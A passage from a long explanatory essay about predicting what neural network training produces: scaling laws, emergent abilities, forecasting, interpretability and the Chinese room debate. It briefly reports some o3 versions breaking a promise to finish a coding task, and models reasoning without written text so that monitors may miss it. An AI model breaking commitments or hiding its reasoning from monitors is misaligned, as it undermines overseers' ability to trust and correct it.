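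Direct comparisons give mixed results. Gwern lists narrow tests in which networks learn about as efficiently as people or animals, including experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. But Frank wrote in 2023 that language models trained on human amounts of text produced incoherent completions at best and couldn't learn from a prompt. Some of the apparent difference may come from the tests, since psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of support, while models are often given hard problems described only in words.

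Efficiency also depends on what the learner is supposed to retain. Gwern points out that large models can sometimes recite a page of text after training on it once, which hardly any person can do. People remember much less of what they read but seem to generalize more reliably from it. Because people and models retain such different amounts of detail, it may not make sense to rank them on a single scale of efficiency.

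For companies, the inefficiency may matter less than it seems. Patel compares the model to a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, but a model can use what it has learned in billions of conversations.

### People are worse at predicting the next word

Models may also need more text because their pretraining task is harder than the one people face. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant.

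Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models came from the unfamiliar way models split text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though this also removed many of the rare names that models can predict and people can't.

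Language models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, so a second experiment asked people for probabilities instead of a single guess. Participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a small model, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. By this measure, too, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less certain, because the method heavily penalizes overconfidence and some participants found the scoring confusing.

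The smallest GPT-2 writes much worse than an ordinary adult, so predicting text and writing it must be quite different skills. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to spread its probabilities over every plausible continuation, including names, spellings and habits of style that don't affect whether the text makes sense. A model uses part of its training text to learn these details, and if we compare it with a person by word counts, we count all of that text as inefficiency.

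High accuracy at prediction doesn't show that a model is good at every skill prediction might involve. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a model could beat people at this task because it stores more general knowledge, and still plan poorly. Gwern suspects that people predict the more important words better than the rest, a difference that an average over all tokens would hide.

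## Can the result be predicted when nobody can follow the steps?

An average over all tokens hides a lot, but engineers can predict averages better than other results of training. Averages are also predictable for the gas in the first section's comparison. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, yet halving its volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure every time. Pressure is the combined effect of many collisions with the walls, and such totals vary less, relative to their size, as the number of contributions grows. If 100 molecules wander independently around a box, the left half typically contains 50, give or take 5, a variation of 10%. For a liter of air, the same variation is less than one part in 100 billion.

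Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of training similar to the gas law. They point out that physicists derive that law for an infinite number of particles, and it works well for real gases. Many theorists similarly suspect that a large network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, whose behavior is simpler to describe. This could be wrong, for example if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get any other way.

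The analogy with a gas is weak in one respect: gas molecules move almost independently, whereas an update changes many related weights together, so we can't assume that the peculiarities of individual weights cancel out. Because a model's loss is an average over a great many tokens, engineers can measure it precisely, but that doesn't guarantee that the loss of the next, larger model will lie on a simple curve. Researchers had to train many models and compare them to find that it usually does.

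### A formula for the final loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of smaller runs and use to predict the loss of a larger one. The best known is DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, which Patel used in the comparison with the brain:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss discussed earlier. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the constants to the same experiments with a more careful procedure. Schaipp reports the refitted values as E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

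With GPT-3's 0.3 trillion tokens, Dᵇ is about 15,800, so the data term is 2,085/15,800, or 0.13. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, Dᵇ is about 88,000 and the term falls to 0.024. Using 110 times as much text lowers the predicted loss by about 0.11, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%. Another 110-fold increase, to 3.6 quadrillion tokens, would lower the loss by only 0.02 more.

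These figures are a long extrapolation, because DeepMind's experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens. They also depend heavily on the choice of fit. With DeepMind's original constants, the data term falls from 0.25 to 0.067, a drop of 0.18 instead of 0.11. The predicted benefit of the extra text is then about 70% larger, though both fits use the same experiments. Some conclusions change less, such as Patel's figure of 8.5 times less data for an infinitely large model, which becomes about 7 times with the new constants.

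The formula also has no obvious way to handle mixture-of-experts models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the parameter term is 0.027 if N is the total of 1.6 trillion parameters, but 0.092 if N is the 49 billion active ones. The difference is nearly three times the whole data term. Companies therefore fit their own formulas to small models of the same design, trained on similar text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

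### From the final loss to the whole curve

The Chinchilla formula ignores how engineers divide the text into batches. Schaipp replaces its data term with two terms, one for the number of tokens per batch, M, and one for the number of updates, K:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Mᵇ + C/Kᶜ

The constants are new and were fitted to the 246 training runs behind the batch-size rule described earlier. The form resembles results from optimization theory, in which both exponents are 1/2. With those exponents, and if B and C are equal, the best way to use a trillion tokens is to make a million updates with a million tokens each. Both terms are then inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of text, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much text. Whatever the exponents are, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla form when the best batch size is used.

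To test the formula, Schaipp held back the runs with the most text for each model size and fitted it to the rest. The formula predicted the held-back runs slightly better than separate formulas for each model size did, although those matched their own fitting data more closely. With only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, or 68 runs, the formula still gave nearly the same rule for the best batch size. Fitting that rule directly to the best run in each group failed badly with so little data.

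However, one of the fitted constants, E, is clearly wrong. It came out close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. A formula can give accurate losses within the range of its data and still be wrong far outside it. On a second collection of runs, the separate formulas for each model size predicted better.

Li and colleagues go further. The formula they used to weigh learning rates, described earlier, gives the loss at every point in a run. It starts with the lowest possible loss and adds R²/(2S), where R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and S is the sum of all the learning rates so far. Each update then adds a noise term,

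η²(G² + X/B)/(2F).

Here η is the update's learning rate, B is its batch size and F is the sum of the learning rates of the updates after it. G measures the size of the average gradient, and X measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary. The latest update has no updates after it, so it needs a slightly different term. Noise from an early update matters little because later updates can correct it.

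The formula also shows how much a falling learning rate helps. Suppose a run makes 100,000 updates with a fixed batch size. With a constant learning rate, the noise terms add up to about 13 times η(G² + X/B)/2. If the rate starts at the same value but falls linearly to zero, they add up to only about 2 times the same expression. The distance term doubles because the learning rates add up to half as much, but late in a long run the noise usually matters more.

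The formula closely matched measured training curves across several learning-rate and batch schedules. But Li and colleagues fitted its four unknown constants to losses they had already measured, so the result shows that training curves have a simple shape. Showing this is easier than predicting a curve before a run begins. Nobody has fully explained why the formula works for real networks, which violate its assumptions.

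Engineers can predict some settings better than they can predict the loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a method that rescales most weight matrices to a fixed overall size after every update. For a model with 208 million parameters, the best learning rate was 24.27/T^0.32, where T is the number of training tokens. The rate fell from 0.015 with 10.4 billion tokens to 0.006 with 166 billion. Predicting each measured rate from the others gave an average error of 1.5%.

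A rate tuned on that small model also worked for much larger runs. In the largest run, a strong baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to reach the same loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining was about 1,600 times larger than that run, so the rule hasn't been tested at full scale. Earlier work with AdamW found the same exponent of 0.32, but nobody knows why the exponents match.

### One loss, different abilities

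It is hard to tell from a predicted loss what a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. A model that gives the right answers a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.61 on those tokens, and one that gives them 99% has a loss of 0.01. The second model almost always gets the answer right and the first almost never does, but this difference lowers the average loss over all text by only 0.0005. That is about a fiftieth of the data term for 33 trillion tokens, and far too small for a scaling law to predict.

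A lower loss can indicate that test scores will improve without indicating how much they will improve on any particular test. In two models, Li and colleagues' batch schedule gave a lower loss than a constant batch size. On eight standard tests for each model, scores were higher with the schedule in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.1 points, and 0.3 points lower in the other.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

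In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In their examples, including three-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

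Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only when all ten are right, a steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden one:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
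|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

More than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, involved two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranked the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them in a similar way.

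This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a correct ten-token answer has little use for a model that gets seven tokens right. Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, regardless of the type of score. In the parity experiments described earlier, the loss itself fell suddenly.

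The same 2024 study also found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss got similar test scores, as long as they had the same training text, tokenization and architecture. Forecasters can therefore predict ability from loss more reliably within one company's series of models than across companies.

### Forecasting test scores

Predicting a test score usually takes two formulas. The first predicts how much probability the model will give to the right answers, and the second converts this probability into a score. Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude of computation, and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a set of science questions.

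Knowing exactly how much probability a model will give the right answer to a multiple-choice question may not be enough to predict whether it will choose that answer. Suppose the right answer gets 30%. If the wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model chooses correctly, but if they get 40%, 20% and 10%, it doesn't. Predicting the score therefore also requires knowing how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

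OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth as much computation. Extrapolating from earlier models would have been misleading on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

More systematic tests have also given mixed results. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a series of small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 1% of the larger models' computation. Their predictions for both larger models were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published data on many tasks and found that scores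 improved smoothly, as scaling laws assume, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly minor changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder because these formulas mostly describe pretraining. A model's score on a difficult math test now depends partly on how well it learned to reason at length after pretraining, so a forecast based on pretraining loss leaves out a large part of the process.

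### How well do people guess?

Without a reliable formula, people have to use judgment, which forecasting contests have tested. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for the following year. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. Their forecast for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 academic subjects, was closer, at 57% compared with an actual 67.5%.

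A larger contest took place from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included experts in the risks it covered and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored their answers to 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did equally well.

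On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than actually occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
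| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should sometimes happen. But four such surprises, all in the same direction, suggest a systematic error. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong, so they don't count as four independent failures. The equal results overall also suggest that skill at forecasting world events doesn't automatically carry over to AI progress.

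AI systems may now forecast as well as the best human forecasters. On the institute's ForecastBench, people and models forecast a wide range of future events. By July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. One system, from the company Cassi AI, appeared slightly ahead, but a system only as accurate as the median forecast would do at least that well about 41% of the time. The questions aren't specifically about AI, so the result doesn't show that models can predict their successors.

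Experts can do poorly even on narrow questions about methods they know. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better in experiments. Twenty-five experts judged pairs from research on language processing and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

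Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. This system got 64.4% of the same questions right. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it got 77%, while OpenAI's o3 without this training did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, whose results had left no trace in the literature, the fine-tuned system still got 63.6%.

The results were therefore at least partly predictable, even though the experts failed to predict them. The descriptions of the ideas contained clues that a system could learn to use without following any weight changes. Published papers are an unusual sample, though, because their authors had reason to think each idea was worth trying. People may do better when one of the ideas is obviously bad.

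### Could there be a mechanics of training?

Simon and colleagues think theory can eventually replace much of this guesswork. They call the theory learning mechanics and want to derive it from first principles. They already have some results, including one about the curvature of the loss.

In the one-weight model from the first section, the curvature of the loss is 8, and training fails to converge once the learning rate reaches 0.25, which is 2/8. Plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In real networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the highest curvature rises during training to about this limit and then stays there. It settles near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and near 100 at 0.02. Researchers have seen this in several kinds of network and call it the edge of stability.

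They can also explain why the curvature stops rising. Once it passes the limit, the weights swing back and forth across the valley, and in a real network these swings push the weights toward flatter regions. This explanation accurately predicts the path of training without requiring anyone to interpret individual weights. For realistic networks, it is still unclear why the curvature rises in the first place.

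Theory can sometimes predict the order in which a network learns. If we remove the nonlinear steps from a network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and under suitable starting conditions we can calculate exactly how training will proceed. The network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but for them the theory gives only a general expectation.

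The result may also depend less on the details of training than you would expect from the number of steps. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The generators had different sets of weights, so each must have followed its own path in training. If such agreement is common, a theory might use the structure of the data to predict what networks learn and ignore much of how they learn it. Simon and colleagues caution that claims about similar internal representations depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

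The scaling laws are the biggest gap in this program. No theory can reliably calculate their exponents from the data and architecture, so engineers still have to measure them by training small models. Simon and colleagues compare the scaling laws to physical laws such as Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. They answer the objection that decades of research have produced no theory by noting that large, successful networks are recent and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. Their reply gives a reason to be patient but doesn't show that such a theory exists.

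### Wolfram's objection

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of Wolfram Research, expects no general theory of this kind. His argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) is based on what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out its outcome is to carry out every step. The halving-and-tripling rule from the first section seems to be irreducible.

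Wolfram supports the argument with experiments on cellular automata, which are rows of colored cells. At each step, a fixed table of 27 entries determines a cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. Wolfram wanted a table that would make a pattern grow from one cell and die out after exactly 40 steps. His program made random changes to the table, one entry at a time, and rejected any that took the lifetime further from 40.

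The search succeeded repeatedly, but the resulting tables worked in different ways, and none followed a procedure that an engineer would recognize. In a related system that combined two rules, Wolfram could build a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but random search usually found a more complicated solution. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones happened to fit.

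These experiments show that a search can find solutions with no simple explanation even when a simple one exists. They are weaker evidence about large neural networks, because Wolfram's search accepted any change that didn't worsen the score, whether or not it made the solution simpler. Ordinary training is often biased toward simple solutions, and weight decay seems to have created that bias in the modular-addition network. That network is a single, very regular example, so it doesn't show that simple mechanisms are typical.

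Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. The gas laws are one example, and he mentions the smooth curves of training as another. He doubts whether we can learn anything from such regularities about how a network processes information. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their own work furthest from psychology.

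### Knowing how a model grew

Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish knowing the training process from knowing the finished model, and this distinction could hold even if learning mechanics succeeds. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they use it to explain why experts and critics misunderstand each other. When critics say that nobody understands what happens inside an AI, engineers take this to mean that nobody understands training, and they reasonably object. The engineers' knowledge comes mostly from experiments with training settings, and almost none of them study the trained weights directly.

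An engineer can use scaling laws to predict a model's loss to within a few percent without knowing whether the model will break a promise to finish a coding task, as some versions of o3 did. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this ignorance leaves engineers much less able to shape a model's behavior. But developers can still test and correct models without knowing how they work, although tests can miss behavior that appears only in other situations.

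Recent changes at two companies support the claim that people understand little about how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of explaining models fully. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, even for a team with full access to the weights. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

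Besides the difficulty, Lindsey cites a growing need for practical tools, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. The team also helps investigate incidents in which models behaved badly, and often needs to find out what the model was considering when it acted.

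Partial understanding is already useful for this work. Anthropic's researchers have made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The company uses monitors based on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The change in priorities is therefore good evidence that nobody can yet explain a large model completely, but only weak evidence that it will never be possible.

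Some researchers are much more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of examples such as a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on weak tools and flaws in the model's architecture. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

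Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step toward explaining how billions of them interact, and the hypothesis concerns networks that have already been trained. If Cammarata is right, engineers could examine a finished model far more thoroughly than Soares and Yudkowsky expect, but they would still need another way to predict, before training begins, which mechanisms it will produce.

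## Does a process too large to picture defeat arguments about what it can learn?

People without a tested way to predict what training will produce often argue from its size. Some say that nobody can imagine 33 trillion tokens, so nobody can rule out anything a model might learn from them. Others can't imagine how many small corrections could produce thought, and conclude that they couldn't. Both arguments rely on the limits of human imagination, and psychologists have measured one of those limits, the ability to judge large numbers.

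### How people judge large numbers

On a 1-meter line that runs from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs 1 millimeter from the left end. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place large numbers on number lines. About half placed them correctly. Nearly all the others put one million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion and spaced numbers evenly within each half, as if "thousand, million, billion, trillion" were equal steps in a count. This second group also tended to be more optimistic about political measures that would achieve very little.

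The magazine Nautilus reports that about 35% of participants followed this rule. They were good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Number words also affect accurate people. *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar, 2017) reports that accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers in the same category, such as the millions, while inaccurate ones pulled their answers toward the middle of the category.

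Size alone may not make numbers hard to judge. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) asked 592 German speakers to place numbers on a line that ended at either 1,000 or 100 million. The numbers were the same in both versions, except that the larger ones had five extra zeros. The typical error was 6% on the line to 1,000 and 7% on the line to 100 million. The researchers suggest that people may have mentally crossed out the zeros, although the numbers in the earlier American studies also ended in zeros. They also note that those studies used a line that ran to a billion.

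If the longer line explains the difference, people start to make errors when a comparison crosses from one number word to the next. Comparisons about training often do this, since they involve thousands of updates, millions of tokens per batch and billions of parameters. The type of task also seems to matter. Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019), in *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, asked people how many trash cans it would take to hold various quantities of marbles, from 20,000 to 4 billion. Their answers differed between orders of magnitude but not between values within one, which is nearly the reverse of the number-line results.

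### Which aids help?

Smaller units help people compare large numbers a little better. In an experiment in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022), people learned the costs of eight government programs and then ranked them from memory. Guessing would put 14 of the 28 pairs of programs in the right order. People who saw national totals got 17.9 right on average, and people who saw the cost per person got 19.2. An unfamiliar unit worked about as well. With costs in "capitol domes" of $20 million each, the average was 19.9, compared with 18.3 for national totals.

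People can also respond less to the same ratio when the numbers are larger. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a relief plan would deal with the economic effects of COVID-19. A payment of $24,000 per person scored about 36 points higher than one of $1,200. A national package of $2 trillion scored only about 10 points higher than one of $100 billion, though the ratio was again 20 to 1. So it helps to state the ratio, or to divide one quantity by another, as in 20 tokens per parameter.

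Approaching a large number in stages can also help. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017) had geology students draw ten time lines, each 1 meter long. The first covered the student's own life and the last covered the Earth's 4.6 billion years. On each line, the students marked where all the earlier ones would begin. A month later, they were less likely than their classmates to misplace events by billions of years, but no more likely to choose the completely correct answer.

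The same method works for training text. Each row of this table represents a new 1-meter line, and its entries show how much of that line the earlier quantities would fill.

| The whole line stands for | Short novel | Largest batch | GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short novel (100,000 tokens) | 1 m | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch (94.4 million) | 1 mm | 1 m | – |
| GPT-3's training text (300 billion) | 0.0003 mm | 0.3 mm | 1 m |
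| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text (33 trillion) | 0.000003 mm | 0.003 mm | 9 mm |

Looking at such a table may not be enough. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues had one class predict where each geological period belonged on a true-to-scale line before seeing the answer. That class placed numbers in the billions more accurately than an earlier class had. Another teacher's students, shown only the finished picture, did no better on those numbers than that teacher's earlier class and scored lower on the exam. Classes in different semesters may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that it helps to guess before seeing the answer.

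Logarithmic scales, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, make some questions easier to answer and others harder. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students a graph of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries. When the students read a value off the graph, 86% were right with an ordinary scale and 42% with a logarithmic one. The correct answer, 300, was about halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, and many students chose 500. But when they were asked which of two countries a new outbreak would resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the ordinary one.

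In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found that a logarithmic scale also made predictions worse. About 2,000 American participants saw the actual death toll up to April 18, 2020, and forecast the total a week later. A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical model. About 41% of those who saw an ordinary scale forecast accurately, compared with 30% of those who saw a logarithmic one, who tended to guess too high. By then, deaths were rising by a fairly steady number per day instead of multiplying, which may be why the ordinary scale did better. Graphs of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, which show clearly whether a trend is continuing but make it easy to forget that each equal step to the right may require ten times as much computation.

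Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than any of this. When Kreis and colleagues asked people to estimate the populations of countries, how often they had dealt with the topic predicted their accuracy about four times as strongly as their skill with the number line. Similarly, a person with a perfect sense of number would not know what 350,000 updates can teach a network.

### Walking into the mill

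Philosophers have long tried to determine what a machine could do by imagining its insides. In 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to picture a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would a windmill. He argued that they would find only "parts pushing one another" and nothing that explained a perception (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*). He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, not to a machine.

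The argument also depends on the premise that a visitor who saw all the parts would recognize an explanation if there were one. This premise is false for at least some abilities. Someone who walked through the modular-addition network would see about 227,000 weights and many multiplications, but no sign of a circle. Nanda and colleagues found the circles only after they ran a Fourier transform. Adding numbers is much easier to explain mechanically than perceiving something, so the example weakens the inference but doesn't show that perception is mechanical.

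Leibniz may have relied less on imagination than his picture of the mill suggests. In *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, Duncan distinguishes three versions of the argument. In a letter of 1702, Leibniz started from his definition of perception as the expression of many things in something simple. Under that definition, a machine made of parts can't perceive, whatever its size. A later version depends on the claim that God would not create arbitrary and inexplicable connections in nature. The famous passage of 1714 also argues from inexplicability, and it is the version most exposed to the objection that we may not have found the explanation yet.

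### The Chinese room and the luminous room

The best-known modern descendant of the mill is John Searle's Chinese room, first published in 1980. By the mid-1990s, well over 100 articles had discussed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Following the rules, he matches the symbols by their shapes and passes back answers that nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, concludes that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese either.

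The philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?*, which makes a parallel argument about light. They set the argument in the 1860s, soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs handle symbols only by their form | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
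| Premise 2 | Minds have thoughts that mean something | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Handling symbols by form is not meaning and is not enough to produce it | Forces are not luminance and are not enough to produce it |
| Conclusion | Programs are not minds and are not enough to produce them | Electricity and magnetism are not light and are not enough to produce it |
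| Supporting picture | A man follows a rule book and understands nothing | A man waves a magnet in a dark room, and it stays dark |

We know that the conclusion about light is false, and the error is in the third premise. That premise looked obvious in the dark room because the man moves the magnet too slowly to make visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in the Churchlands' estimate. His magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but if he moves it back and forth once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometers long, more than three quarters of the distance to the Moon, and much too weak for an eye to detect.

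The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object that he isn't entitled to his third premise, which they say already carries 90% of the weight of his conclusion. They also point out that intelligent people have made this kind of mistake before. George Berkeley couldn't see how waves in the air could be sound, and William Blake and Goethe couldn't see how small particles could be light.

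The Chinese room's speed and size make the thought experiment misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs roughly 98 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, two for each active parameter. A man who did one per second without sleeping would need about 3,100 years per token. When we read the story, we imagine someone shuffling cards for an afternoon, and our sense of what that person understands is a poor guide to a process that takes thousands of years. This removes a reason to believe that the room doesn't understand, but it gives no reason to believe that it does.

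### Searle's answer about size

Searle replies that he never relied on how the room looks. He considers the third premise a logical truth, and he supports it with a variation on the story. The man decides to read the symbols as chess moves, while someone watching through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct, so he concludes that they have no meaning of their own.

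Searle also rejects the comparison with light. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, so scientists could discover that they light up a room. The zeros and ones of a program are abstract, and he argues that we already know everything relevant about them. A real computer does have physical effects, such as heat and noise. Searle accepts that consciousness could logically be one of them, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But in that case the hardware would be causing the consciousness, and the view he attacks, which he calls strong AI, holds that the hardware is irrelevant and that any system with the right program must have a mind.

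Searle argues that making the system bigger doesn't help. If someone objects that the whole room understands even though the man doesn't, Searle has the man memorize the rule book and do everything in his head, so that he is the whole system and still understands nothing. If someone objects that a brain works in parallel, Searle replaces the room with a gym full of people who each do part of a neural network's work. One person could do the same calculation in sequence, so if it produces no understanding in one case, it produces none in the other.

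The Churchlands answer that a gym would be far too small. With one person for each connection in the brain, the simulation would need 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They think we should assume by default that such a system would think, though they say this isn't guaranteed. They add that it is irrelevant that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no single neuron understands English.

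Searle is right that if handling symbols never produces meaning, doing it on a larger scale won't either. But whether it ever does is the question in dispute, and neither the small room nor the enormous gym can settle it. His chess example is also less convincing for a long conversation than for a few symbols. Someone could always invent a key that translated a year of Chinese answers into chess games, but the key would have to contain most of the chess itself.

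Searle and the Churchlands are closer than their exchange suggests. Searle says he hasn't tried to prove that "a computer cannot think", and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. The Churchlands doubt that traditional rule-based AI would ever produce one, because it is slow and performs poorly at tasks that brains do easily. Neither side argues that a system must understand because it is unimaginably large.

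### A system can perform without understanding

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room answers questions as well as a native speaker, so it can't show that a program will fail at any task. Even if the argument shows that a program doesn't understand language, it doesn't follow that a language model will never translate a poem or prove a theorem.

People combined these claims long before language models existed. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) described the common view that computers can do many things that would require a person to think, but merely imitate thought because they obey simple commands. Better performance can't refute this view, because people who hold it already accept that computers can do these things and deny only that doing them involves thinking.

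Searle illustrates the distinction with digestion. A computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he argues that a simulation of thinking likewise won't think. But a calculation produces a number rather than something physical, so a simulated mathematician who multiplies 17 by 23 gets the real answer, 391. Searle could accept this, since he holds that a computer can give the right answer without thinking about numbers.

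Which of the two matters depends on what we want to know. A company that buys translation software needs it to translate well, regardless of what happens inside it. Someone who asks whether a model has thoughts of its own needs evidence that a translation test can't provide.

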